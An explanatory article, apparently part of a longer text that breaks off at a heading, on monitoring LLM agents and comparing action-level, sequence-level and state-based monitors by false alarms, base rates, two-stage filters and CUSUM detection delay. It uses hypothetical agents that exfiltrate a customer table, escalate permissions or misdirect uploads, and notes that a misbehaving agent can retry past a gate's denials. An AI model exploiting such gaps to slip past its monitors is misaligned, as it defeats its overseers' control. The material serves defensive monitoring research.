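# Monitoring LLM agents by action, by sequence and by state: how detection errors and delays differ

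## What an agent monitor examines and how its errors are counted

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools, so it can run shell commands, edit files, query databases and make web requests as well as write text. An agent monitor is a separate program that checks what the agent does and raises an alarm, or stops the agent, when something looks harmful. Developers use monitors because they can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. Some monitors are lists of fixed rules, but many are now language models themselves. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes it as common practice to have an LLM review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as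 poorly understood.

An action-level monitor judges one action at a time. A sequence-level monitor judges several steps together, up to a whole run. A run is one attempt at one task, from first step to last, which papers also call a "trajectory", "episode" or "session". A state-based monitor examines the agent's environment, such as its files, databases, accounts and permissions, rather than the record of what the agent did.

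### The agent loop and what it leaves behind

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The program around the model, the harness, sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model outputs a final message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

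*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gives the usual notation. After t steps the record is

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

where aᵢ is the action at step i and oᵢ is the observation that the environment returned. The agent picks its next action on the basis of the task and this whole record. Actions also change things, and *ProbGuard* (2025) accordingly models a run as a chain of states joined by actions, v₀ → v₁ → v₂ and so on, where each v describes the condition of the whole system at that moment. So a run leaves behind a record and a changed environment. The observations in the record are glimpses of the environment, often no more than a line confirming that a command succeeded.

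The record a monitor examines can be incomplete. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, so anyone who wants to monitor the full history has to log it separately. A transcript can also miss activity below the level of tool calls. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tampered tool package that silently reads a credentials file and posts it to an attacker while the agent does ordinary work. The agent's transcript may show nothing wrong. A trace of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, does show the theft, but it is large, averaging about 3,500 events per session in the paper. The trace also records only events and doesn't show the state they produced.

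### One run under each design

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent reads the customer table, compresses a copy into an archive, uploads the archive to a storage address outside the company, and then gives a view-only account permission to edit the database. Nobody asked for the upload or the permission change, so the onset (the first step at which the run goes wrong) is step 3, the upload.

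An action-level monitor that reads only the current command has little information to judge by, because each command could be part of legitimate work. An agent has to read a table to tidy it, and compressing files is common. The upload might be a backup, and the command alone doesn't show whether it is legitimate unless the monitor has a list of approved addresses. Changing a permission is routine database administration. The monitor's advantage is that it can assess the upload before it happens.

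A sequence-level monitor also examines the earlier steps, which show that the archive leaving the company contains the customer table. The combination of customer data and a transfer out of the company first appears when the agent proposes step 3, so no sequence-level monitor can recognise it sooner. A monitor that scores only finished runs gives its verdict after step 4.

A state-based monitor finds nothing after step 1, because reading a table doesn't change it. (Evaluations that compare tool calls against a reference often skip reads for this reason. *AgentSpy* (2026) counts them because reading a folder of private keys can break a prohibition without changing any file.) Step 2 creates a new archive on the disk, which is harmless in itself. Step 3 puts a copy of the table on a machine that the company can't inspect, while the company's own database stays unchanged. Only step 4 leaves a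 lasting mark, a changed permission that a check the next morning would still find even if nobody had recorded the run.

So the monitor that looks at the environment misses the worst thing the agent did. In other cases, the only evidence is in the environment. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) describes an agent that emails a slide deck to a group, as its user requested. The record looks like routine internal mail, but the group's member list, which the agent never opened, includes an outside address.

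What a state-based monitor catches also depends on what it compares the environment with. It may use a specification check, a fixed rule that states what must or must not be true, such as "only administrators may edit the customer table". That rule fires at step 4. It may instead use an anomaly detector, which learns what is normal and flags departures from it without any definition of harm. An anomaly detector could catch the permission change if permissions rarely change there, but it could also fire when an honest agent deletes 40,000 duplicate customers as part of its tidying task. Monitoring a machine's state is an old idea in computer security. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency, lists file modifications and configuration changes among the things a monitor on a single computer might watch.

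### Three choices behind the labels

The names of the designs conflate three choices that a builder can make separately: whether the monitor judges one action or a run, how much history it reads, and whether it reads the record or the environment.

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode reads the whole session so far and then blocks or allows the next command, so its verdict is action-level and its evidence is sequence-level. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a similar but rule-based monitor for an agent that responds to computer incidents. It blocks a destructive repair if the required approval is missing or stale, so an identical repair command can pass in one run and be blocked in another.

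An action-level verdict can also depend on the environment's state. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends each tool call, works out the state it would produce, and allows it only if that state complies with the policy. This requires a model of what every call does to the environment, which is easy to write for a permission change and much harder for a script of several hundred lines. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points to a simpler version, tested on airline bookings, that checks a proposed call against the environment's current state. It also cites a system that uses one set of temporal rules both to score completed runs and to block single calls, so the unit being judged is a setting.

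When a "sequence-level" monitor beats an "action-level" one, the gain may come from the extra history or merely from counting errors by run instead of by action. Monitors can also differ in whether a fixed check or an LLM reads the evidence. Setia and colleagues criticise an earlier system because it paired fixed rules over a device's state with a judge that read screenshots, so nobody can tell whether the difference in evidence or in mechanism produced the result.

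The term "action-only" can be misread. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, which is about monitoring a model's written reasoning, it means that the monitor reads actions without the reasoning, not that it reads one action at a time. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) also work without the agent's reasoning, and they read entire runs.

### Recall, precision and the threshold

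Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 runs, of which 20 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate, also known as the false negative rate, is the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and here it is only 16 of 65, about 25%. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 2%. (Plain accuracy is of little use at such a base rate. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 98% of these runs, and this one is right about 94.7%.)

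People often expect a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate to be right most of the time when it fires. Whether it is depends on the base rate. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) includes a test set in which 8.1% of the runs are harmful. At that rate, the monitor in the table, unchanged, would have a precision of about 58%. Precision measured in an experiment is therefore a poor guide to precision in deployment without an estimate of how common harm is there.

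Most monitors produce a score, and the operator sets a threshold, the lowest score that counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Its effect can also depend on how the monitor handles missing scores. The LLM monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* rate each run's suspiciousness from 1 to 10, and a run receives a 5 when no valid score comes back, for instance because the monitoring model refused to answer. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 therefore changes every refusal from an alarm to a pass.

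AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked harmful case scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But AUROC covers every threshold, including those that would flag a third of all harmless runs, which is too many for any operator to accept. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that its monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745 on 1,882 runs from another project, 771 of them failures. When limited to a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor detected 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught.

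### Rates per action and rates per run

Suppose that each of the 1,000 runs contains 20 actions, and that each false alarm in the table came from a single action in a different run. The 980 harmless runs contain 19,600 actions, and the monitor wrongly flagged 49 of them. Its false positive rate is 0.25% per action and 5% per run. Two papers could each report one of these rates for the same monitor, and a reader comparing them would conclude that one monitor was twenty times better.

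The conversion between the two rates depends on how long runs are and on whether false alarms bunch together. If the 49 alarms had all fallen within ten harmless runs, the rate per action would still be 0.25%, but the rate per run would drop to about 1%. Recall also depends on whether actions or runs are counted. The database run contains two harmful actions, so a monitor that flags the permission change but misses the upload has a recall of 50% per action and 100% per run. As early as 2003, NIST tied the false alarm rate of intrusion detectors to a given environment and a particular time frame, so false alarms can also be counted per day. Some data can only be scored by session. King and colleagues label whole sessions because their test for whether an attack took effect uses evidence from the full session.

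### Delay, scoring time and the power to block

Detection delay is the number of steps, or the time, between onset and the alarm. Felicia and colleagues record it as negative when the alarm comes first. In the database run, where onset is at step 3, an alarm at step 4 has a delay of 1 and an alarm at step 1 has a delay of −2. They treat the early alarm as false because the agent had done nothing wrong yet, whereas ordinary scoring by run would count it as a success. Average delays can mislead because an alarm two steps early and another two steps late average to zero. The average also leaves out runs the monitor misses, so a monitor that fires only on blatant cases can have a short average delay even if it misses many others.

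Scoring time, the time a monitor needs to compute one verdict, is a separate measure. The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* needs only 163 microseconds per step, but it also needs several steps of misbehaviour before it can detect a failure. In that outside collection, it detected none of the failures whose runs ended within three steps of onset, which were 61% of the total. The state-reading LLM judge of Setia and colleagues starts only when the run is over, and it took about 90 seconds per run on average with one of the two models they tried.

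How much either quantity matters depends on whether the monitor can stop an action. A gate checks an action before the harness executes it and can block it, while a review happens afterwards. Security engineers have long made much the same distinction. NIST's 2007 bulletin defines an intrusion prevention system as a detection system that can also try to stop the incident. The survey of agent controls in *guardscope* (2026) likewise separates tools that observe behaviour from gateways that check tool calls against a policy. King and colleagues assume a reviewer who receives one completed session. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of review for the company's internal agents, from automated checks to human responders.

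In the database run, a gate that blocks step 3 keeps the customer table inside the company. A review after step 4 can reverse the permission, but the table has already left. The agent has to wait for the gate's verdict on each call, so a two-second check adds ten minutes to a run of 300 calls. A gate's false alarms also interrupt legitimate work, while false alarms in a later review mostly take up the reviewer's time.

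A fair test of action-level, sequence-level and state-based monitors has to vary one design choice at a time, because each label covers several. Setia and colleagues do this by keeping the judge model and the definition of harm fixed and changing only what the judge can read. Action-level monitors are commonly expected to be quick but to miss harm that comes from a combination of steps, and sequence-level monitors to catch more of that harm, but later. State-based monitors are expected to catch the widest range of harm, since many routes lead to the same damaged state, and to raise the most false alarms, since environments constantly change for innocent reasons. Each expectation is plausible, but the database run casts doubt on the wide coverage expected of state-based monitors, because the upload left no trace in any state the company could inspect.

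## Theory: how small error rates per action become large ones per run

An action-level monitor gives a separate verdict on every action, so each extra action is another chance of a false alarm. Let f be its false positive rate per action, and assume for now that its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one action makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The monitor passes one harmless action with probability 1 − f, and passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of n actions is therefore

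1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-alarm rate of f = 0.4% per action for the gate in the company's coding agent. At that rate, a harmless run of 100 judged actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, and a run of 200 has a 55% chance. To keep that chance at 5% for runs of 200 actions, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 3,900.

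Here n counts only the actions that the monitor judges. Many gates exempt actions such as reading a file, which makes n smaller. But the exempted actions are usually easy to judge correctly, so exempting them tends to prevent few false alarms.

### Clustered errors

Errors are rarely independent. Much of what confuses a monitor lasts for a whole run, such as an unfamiliar tool, an ambiguous request from the user, or a company server with an address that looks external. A monitor that wrongly flags one upload to that server will probably flag the next one too. Clustered false alarms affect fewer runs than the formula predicts, although the average number per run is still nf.

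Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the limits. Whatever the pattern of dependence, the false positive rate per run lies between f and nf, with a ceiling of 100%. It equals f if the errors in a run always come together, and nf if no run ever contains more than one. For f = 0.4%:

| Judged actions per run | Average false alarms per run | Chance of at least one, if independent | Possible range |
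|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 8% | 0.4% to 8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.4% to 40% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% | 0.4% to 80% |
| 300 | 1.2 | 70% | 0.4% to 100% |

At 100 actions, clustering of false alarms in the same runs could lower the share of runs with at least one from 33% to almost zero, while spreading them across separate runs could raise it only to 40%. Unequal run lengths also lower this share, because a very long run has several false alarms but counts only once.

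Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on agents that another agent was pressing to reveal a secret. The probe scored each call to the model before the model wrote its output, with a threshold set to flag 5% of calls in harmless control runs. The runs in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If errors were independent, about 69% of those runs would have had at least one flag. Raghav observed 59%, so the errors did cluster, but the formula that assumes independence was not far off.

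There is less evidence from deployment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a denial. The formula gives 10% for runs of about 26 judged actions. But Anthropic doesn't give the length of the sessions, and some of the denials were presumably correct, so the figure is consistent with the formula but doesn't test it.

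A builder can avoid the independence assumption by using whole runs to set the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. To control that risk, the builder records the highest score in each harmless run and picks a threshold that only a small share of those maxima exceed, such as 5%. The maxima already reflect any clustering of false alarms within runs. However, the stricter threshold lowers recall. Raghav's probe caught 82% of leaking calls at the per-call threshold, but 21% at a threshold strict enough to flag only about one in twenty of the runs without a leak.

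### Several chances to catch harm

By the same algebra, a monitor is more likely to catch at least one harmful action when a run contains several. With recall r per action and k harmful actions, the chance is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, again assuming independence. The gate in the example misses 17% of harmful actions, so r is 83%. With two harmful actions in a run the chance rises to 97%, and with three to 99.5%.

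But misses also cluster. Anthropic found that in most of its gate's misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. A classifier that treats the request as consent once will probably do so again ten actions later. If missing one harmful action in a run always meant missing the rest, recall per run would stay at 83% however many harmful actions the run contained.

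Extra chances to detect a problem also don't help when they come after harm that can't be undone. In the database run, a gate with independent 83% recall on the upload and on the permission change has a 97% chance of blocking at least one of them, but it still misses the upload, which exposes the customer table, 17% of the time. For irreversible harm, the relevant measure is recall on the irreversible action itself.

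Ordinary scoring by run also inflates recall, because it counts any alarm in a harmful run as a detection. For runs of 100 harmless actions and one harmful one, it raises the gate's recall from 83% to 89% by crediting false alarms in runs where the gate missed the harmful action.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose 1,000 out of a million actions are harmful. The gate flags 830 of them, along with 0.4% of the 999,000 harmless actions, which is 3,996. So 830 of its 4,826 alarms are correct, a precision of about 17%. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the gate raises 83 correct alarms and about 4,000 false ones per million actions, and precision drops to about 2%.

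In general, N actions with base rate b produce rbN correct alarms and f(1 − b)N false ones. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives the precision formula of the previous section. Dividing them by the false alarms gives a version that is easier to reason with:

correct alarms / false alarms = (r / f) × (b / (1 − b)).

For the example gate, r/f is about 208, so an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by about 208. Precision is still only 17%, because the odds before the alarm were 1 to 999. Perfect recall would raise precision to just 20%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 29%.

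Security researchers met this problem long before LLM agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records show signs of an intrusion. A detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%, or 58% with a more realistic recall of 70%. Axelsson also calculated that if the site tolerates 100 false alarms a day, and ten records count as one event, the false positive rate can be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, even a detector with perfect recall has a precision of about 2%.

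Axelsson's requirement of fewer than 1 false alarm in 100,000 events depends mainly on how people respond to alarms. One security officer could easily investigate a handful a day, so workload alone doesn't require such a strict rate. Axelsson worried that an officer who finds most alarms to be false would learn to ignore them all. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false, but Axelsson acknowledged having no such studies from computer security. The requirement is therefore based on assumed intrusion rates and a guess about how many false alarms people will tolerate, and it would change if either did.

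Real alert logs suggest the pessimism was justified. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre. Analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of all alerts were connected to successful attacks. At least 27% came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. Security analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers. An alarm raised when an agent deletes a database table at its user's request would be a benign trigger too. Whether that alarm counts as false depends on how the evaluator defines harm.

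Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the base-rate effect on agent monitors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They calculated that at an attack rate of 2%, a simple trained detector with a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every correct one. The kind of harmless run affected precision nearly as much as the attack rate did. Precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% against those that are hard to tell from attacks.

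*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes a similar correction. Its detector had a precision of 97% to 99% on test data in which 87% of the runs were failures. At a 10% false positive rate, it would have a precision of 25% if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at a stated base rate as a standard metric, which makes results from different test sets easier to compare.

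Precision per run also depends on how harmful actions are distributed across runs. The example still has one harmful action in 1,000, runs of 100 actions and independent errors. If each harmful action falls in a different run, one run in ten is harmful, and 23% of the runs with an alarm are harmful. If each harmful run contains ten harmful actions, only one run in a hundred is harmful, and precision falls to 3%, even though the monitor and its rates per action are the same. Axelsson acknowledged avoiding a version of this problem by fixing the unit at ten audit records.

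### Making false alarms cheaper

Axelsson assumed that every alarm goes to a person. A gate can instead return the denial to the agent, which tries another approach. According to Anthropic, a false positive in its gate leads to a single retry. The chance of at least one false alarm per run then matters much less than the average number, which is 0.4 per 100 actions, or one wasted retry every 250 actions. That rate seems tolerable even at a precision of 2%.

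Retries have to be limited, and Anthropic's gate stops the agent and escalates to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If errors were independent, three false denials in a row would occur in roughly one in 80,000 runs of 200 actions. But a retry usually resembles the action just blocked, so the true rate is probably much higher.

The other, more serious problem is that a misbehaving agent can retry after a denial as easily as an honest one. Suppose an agent keeps attempting the same harm by slightly different means, and the gate's verdicts are independent with 83% recall. The chance that at least one of its first three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Anthropic's denials include an instruction not to work around the block, which should help with an agent that is merely overeager but is a weak defence against one that isn't cooperating.

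Ranking alarms is another answer to Axelsson. A team with time for 50 alarms a day can read the 50 most suspicious and set the rest aside. *Structural Baselines* recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alarms a team can handle, for a similar reason. But ranking only helps if correct alarms tend to rank above false ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that, across four pairings of dataset and monitor, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms came from safe runs. False and correct alarms often had similar scores, so sorting by the monitor's score left them mixed together. Other information may sort them better. In their network data, Yang and colleagues found that rare or abnormal patterns of alerts could help isolate real attacks.

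An operator can also wait before responding to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses these waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector pointless. If an agent can upload a database in one command, an operator who waits loses the chance to prevent the harm.

### The algebra of two-stage filters

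The most common remedy is a cheap second check on whatever the first one flags. Let the fast check have recall r₁ and false positive rate f₁. Let r₂ be the share of its correct alarms that the slower check confirms, and f₂ the share of its false alarms that the slower check also confirms. An alarm needs both checks to agree, so for the whole filter

r = r₁r₂ and f = f₁f₂.

Neither r₂ nor f₂ can exceed 1, so the slower check can only remove alarms. It can lower the false positive rate but cannot raise recall, because it never examines the harmful actions that the fast check did not flag. Precision improves whenever r₂ is larger than f₂.

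According to Anthropic's published figures, the fast check in its gate has a false positive rate of 8.5% and misses 6.6% of harmful actions. The full filter, which adds a slower check, has a false positive rate of 0.4% and misses 17%. Dividing the full filter's false positive and detection rates by those of the fast check gives f₂ ≈ 4.7% and r₂ ≈ 89%, so the slower check dismisses about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, adding the slower check raises precision from about 1% to 17%. Used alone, the fast check would almost certainly interrupt any run of 100 judged actions at least once.

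A two-stage filter can still have better recall than a single check at the same false positive rate, because the builder can set the fast check to flag much more than would otherwise be tolerable and rely on the slower check to clear most of the false positives. The filter's overall recall cannot exceed r₁, the recall of the fast check.

Multiplying the error rates of two checks measured separately gives the wrong answer if both tend to err on the same actions, because f₂ is the second check's error rate among actions the first has already got wrong. Raghav paired the probe with a text-based detector that read the same input, and halted the agent only when both flagged a call. With the share of wrongly halted runs held to at most one in twenty, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. Raghav concludes that the second check should have different information,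 such as the drafted reply, which the probe has not yet read.

### What to expect from an action-level monitor

If these calculations are roughly right, an action-level monitor's false positive rate per run should rise steadily with run length. A monitor that does very well on a benchmark of 20-step tasks may interrupt most runs of 300 steps. When an action-level monitor catches harm, it should do so quickly. If every action from the onset of harm is harmful and equally easy to recognise, the example gate flags the first harmful action in 83% of runs and the second in another 14%.

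This doesn't establish that judging whole runs would produce fewer false alarms. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLM monitors step-by-step solutions to physics problems. When the monitors judged one step at a time and any flag counted against the whole solution, the weakest wrongly flagged about 82% of the sound solutions and the best about 3%. The reported accuracy and miss rates imply an average false positive rate of about 35% across the eight monitors, compared with 34% when the same monitors judged whole solutions. Physics solutions aren't agent actions, and the step-by-step monitors couldn't read ahead. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a monitor has the same f whether it judges a step or a run.

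The value of f also changes with the agent and the task. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, a fixed threshold produced three times the intended rate of false alarms on runs from a different agent. Abbasi and colleagues tested a released monitor that judges each action and flags a run if it flags any action. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 31.3% on another. A rate of 0.4% measured on one company's traffic may be several times higher elsewhere.

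Confirming a small error rate also takes a lot of data. Gao shows that certifying a threshold at a 5% false positive rate, with 95% confidence, takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives about 750 for a rate of 0.4%, and about 300,000 for Axelsson's 1 in 100,000. Hundreds of actions from a few long runs don't meet the requirement, because they aren't independent. Recall is even harder to measure precisely, because it requires real examples of harm. The 83% in this section comes from 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be 70% or 90%.

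The base rate is the least certain number. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. That is a rate of at most about one in 10,000. This rate counts only alerts, not harm, so it excludes whatever the monitor missed, including any harm that no single action would have revealed.

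## Theory: what a sequence reveals and why waiting for it costs time

Some harm cannot be detected from any single action. Suppose an accounting firm's agent sends records to two clients, A and B. In every run it reads one client's records, compresses them into an archive that always has the same name, and uploads the archive to one client's server. In harmless runs the records go to the client they belong to, and in harmful runs they go to the other client. In both kinds of run, the agent reads A's records half the time and B's the other half.

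The agent reads A's records in half of the harmless runs and half of the harmful ones. The same is true of reading B's records and of each of the two uploads, and the agent compresses an archive in every run. Because each command is equally common in both kinds of run, a monitor that reads only the current command cannot tell them apart, however capable its model is. Whichever commands it flags, its recall per action equals its false positive rate and its precision equals the base rate. A monitor that reads the first and third commands together classifies every run correctly.

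The general rule compares two distributions. Let p₁(a) be the share of actions in harmful runs that are of type a, and p₀(a) the share in harmless runs. The largest gap between recall and false positive rate that any test of one action can reach is

max (r − f) = ½ Σ |p₁(a) − p₀(a)|,

with the sum running over all types of action. In the accounting example it is 0. The same formula applied to whole runs gives 1, which means perfect separation. (Counting by run can blur this. A rule that flags any command mentioning client A fires in every harmful run and in only half the harmless ones. It manages that by pooling verdicts from two steps, which is already a crude sequence-level judgement.)

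Extra history can't lower this ceiling, because a monitor can ignore it, but a real monitor may still read a long record less accurately than a short one. Real cases are also rarely this clear-cut, because a leak often involves an unusual address or file, which makes the upload command itself somewhat suspicious. The argument proves that harm invisible to single-action tests can exist, but measurement is needed to find out how common it is.

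### Adding up weak evidence

History also helps when several actions are each slightly suspicious and none is conclusive. The log-likelihood ratio expresses how suspicious a step is:

z = ln (p₁(x) / p₀(x)),

where x is whatever the monitor observes at that step. A step three times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one has z = ln 3, about 1.1. A step half as likely has z of about −0.7. The unit is the nat. If steps are independent, adding their z values amounts to multiplying the odds of harm, so three steps with z = 1.1 multiply the odds by 27.

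Abraham Wald turned this into a procedure in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes how the test adds up z from the first observation and stops when the sum leaves a fixed range. The test classifies the run as harmful if the sum goes above the upper threshold and as harmless if it goes below the lower one. An upper threshold of ln 100, about 4.6, keeps the chance of classifying a harmless run as harmful to at most 1%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer steps on average, provided the steps are independent and identically distributed.

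Wald's test assumes that a run is either harmful or harmless from start to finish, so it is poorly suited to an agent that works properly for 40 steps and then goes wrong. If harmless steps add −0.5 to the sum on average, the test will declare the run harmless and stop long before step 40. Removing the lower threshold doesn't help much, because the sum would be about −20 by step 40, and harmful steps averaging +0.5 would take another 40 steps just to bring it back to zero.

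The statistician E. S. Page proposed a fix in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM rule, which never lets the sum fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ), with S₀ = 0.

The alarm sounds when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. If z is the exact log-likelihood ratio, κ can be zero, because z averages below zero before onset and above zero after it. Many monitors produce a different score, such as a suspicion rating from 0 to 10, and κ is then needed to centre it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses the textbook value for κ, halfway between the average score of harmless steps and the average score of harmful ones.

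Suppose the ratings average 2 on harmless steps and 4 on harmful ones, so κ = 3, and the operator sets h = 5. An action-level monitor with the same ratings flags any step rated 7 or more. Onset is at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating zₜ | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| zₜ − κ | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

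No rating comes near 7, but the sum reaches 5 at step 8, a delay of three steps. The mildly odd step 3 has no lasting effect. An action-level threshold of 5 would have caught the run at onset, but it would also flag every harmless step that scores 5.

Accumulating evidence helps more when the signal is fainter. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) contrasts CUSUM with the Shewhart chart, an older tool from factory quality control that compares each measurement on its own with fixed limits. The chart is the statistical counterpart of an action-level monitor. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and one false alarm per 10,000 steps is tolerated. If the onset of harmful behavior raises the mean score by one standard deviation, each harmful step crosses the chart's limit about 0.3% of the time, so the chart takes about 300 steps on average to raise an alarm, while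 CUSUM takes fewer than 20. If the onset raises the mean by three standard deviations, the chart takes about four steps and CUSUM about two.

Summing the scores of separate actions cannot detect the misdirected upload in the accounting example, because every command there has z = 0. The monitor has to score each step given the steps before it, using the probability of an upload to B after reading A's records. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a generalised CUSUM that does this. With those conditional probabilities, the misdirected upload is impossible in a harmless run, so it sets off the alarm at once. A monitor can therefore use a sequence either to accumulate weak evidence, which requires waiting, or to recognise a telling combination of steps, which does not. In the second case, it can raise the alarm on the step that completes the combination, so it can serve as a gate.

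### The price in steps

Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how long the wait must be. Let γ be the average number of steps between false alarms while the agent behaves, and let I be the average log-likelihood ratio of a step after onset, which measures the information each step carries. When γ is large, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / I.

A threshold of h = ln γ keeps false alarms at least γ steps apart on average. Each harmful step raises the sum by I on average, so detection takes about (ln γ)/I steps. Lorden proved that no rule can beat this delay as γ grows, and that CUSUM achieves it. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any γ.

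The shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats per step. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay is therefore 9.2 / 0.5, or about 18 steps. Many agent runs are shorter than that.

| Information per step | One false alarm per 100 steps | Per 10,000 steps | Per 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 46 steps | 92 steps | 138 steps |
| 0.5 nats | 9 steps | 18 steps | 28 steps |
| 2 nats | 2 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |

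The formula ignores a constant of a few steps, but it correctly predicts the trade-off between false alarms and delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a closely related rule on the one-standard-deviation shift. When they cut the chance of an alarm before onset a hundredfold, from about 1 in 1,800 to about 1 in 180,000, the average delay rose from 18.6 to 27.6 steps, which matches the nine-step increase the formula predicts.

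At 0.5 nats of information per step, each tenfold cut in false alarms therefore adds only about 4.6 steps of delay. A fainter signal lengthens the whole delay, which doubles when the information per step halves. Improving how each step is scored will usually help more than tuning the threshold.

A short run may not leave enough time to detect a failure. If a 20-step run goes wrong halfway through, the remaining ten steps add about 5 nats, little more than half of the 9.2 needed, and most such runs end before the alarm. The operator could lower the threshold, but reducing the average delay to five steps would mean accepting a false alarm about every 12 steps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* applies CUSUM to several measures of surprise, so the same trade-off between delay and false alarms applies. In a 300-step run, a delay of 18 steps is relatively short. That is tolerable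 if the agent is slowly weakening a test suite, but the alarm comes too late if the first harmful step deleted the backups.

### When the formula's assumptions fail

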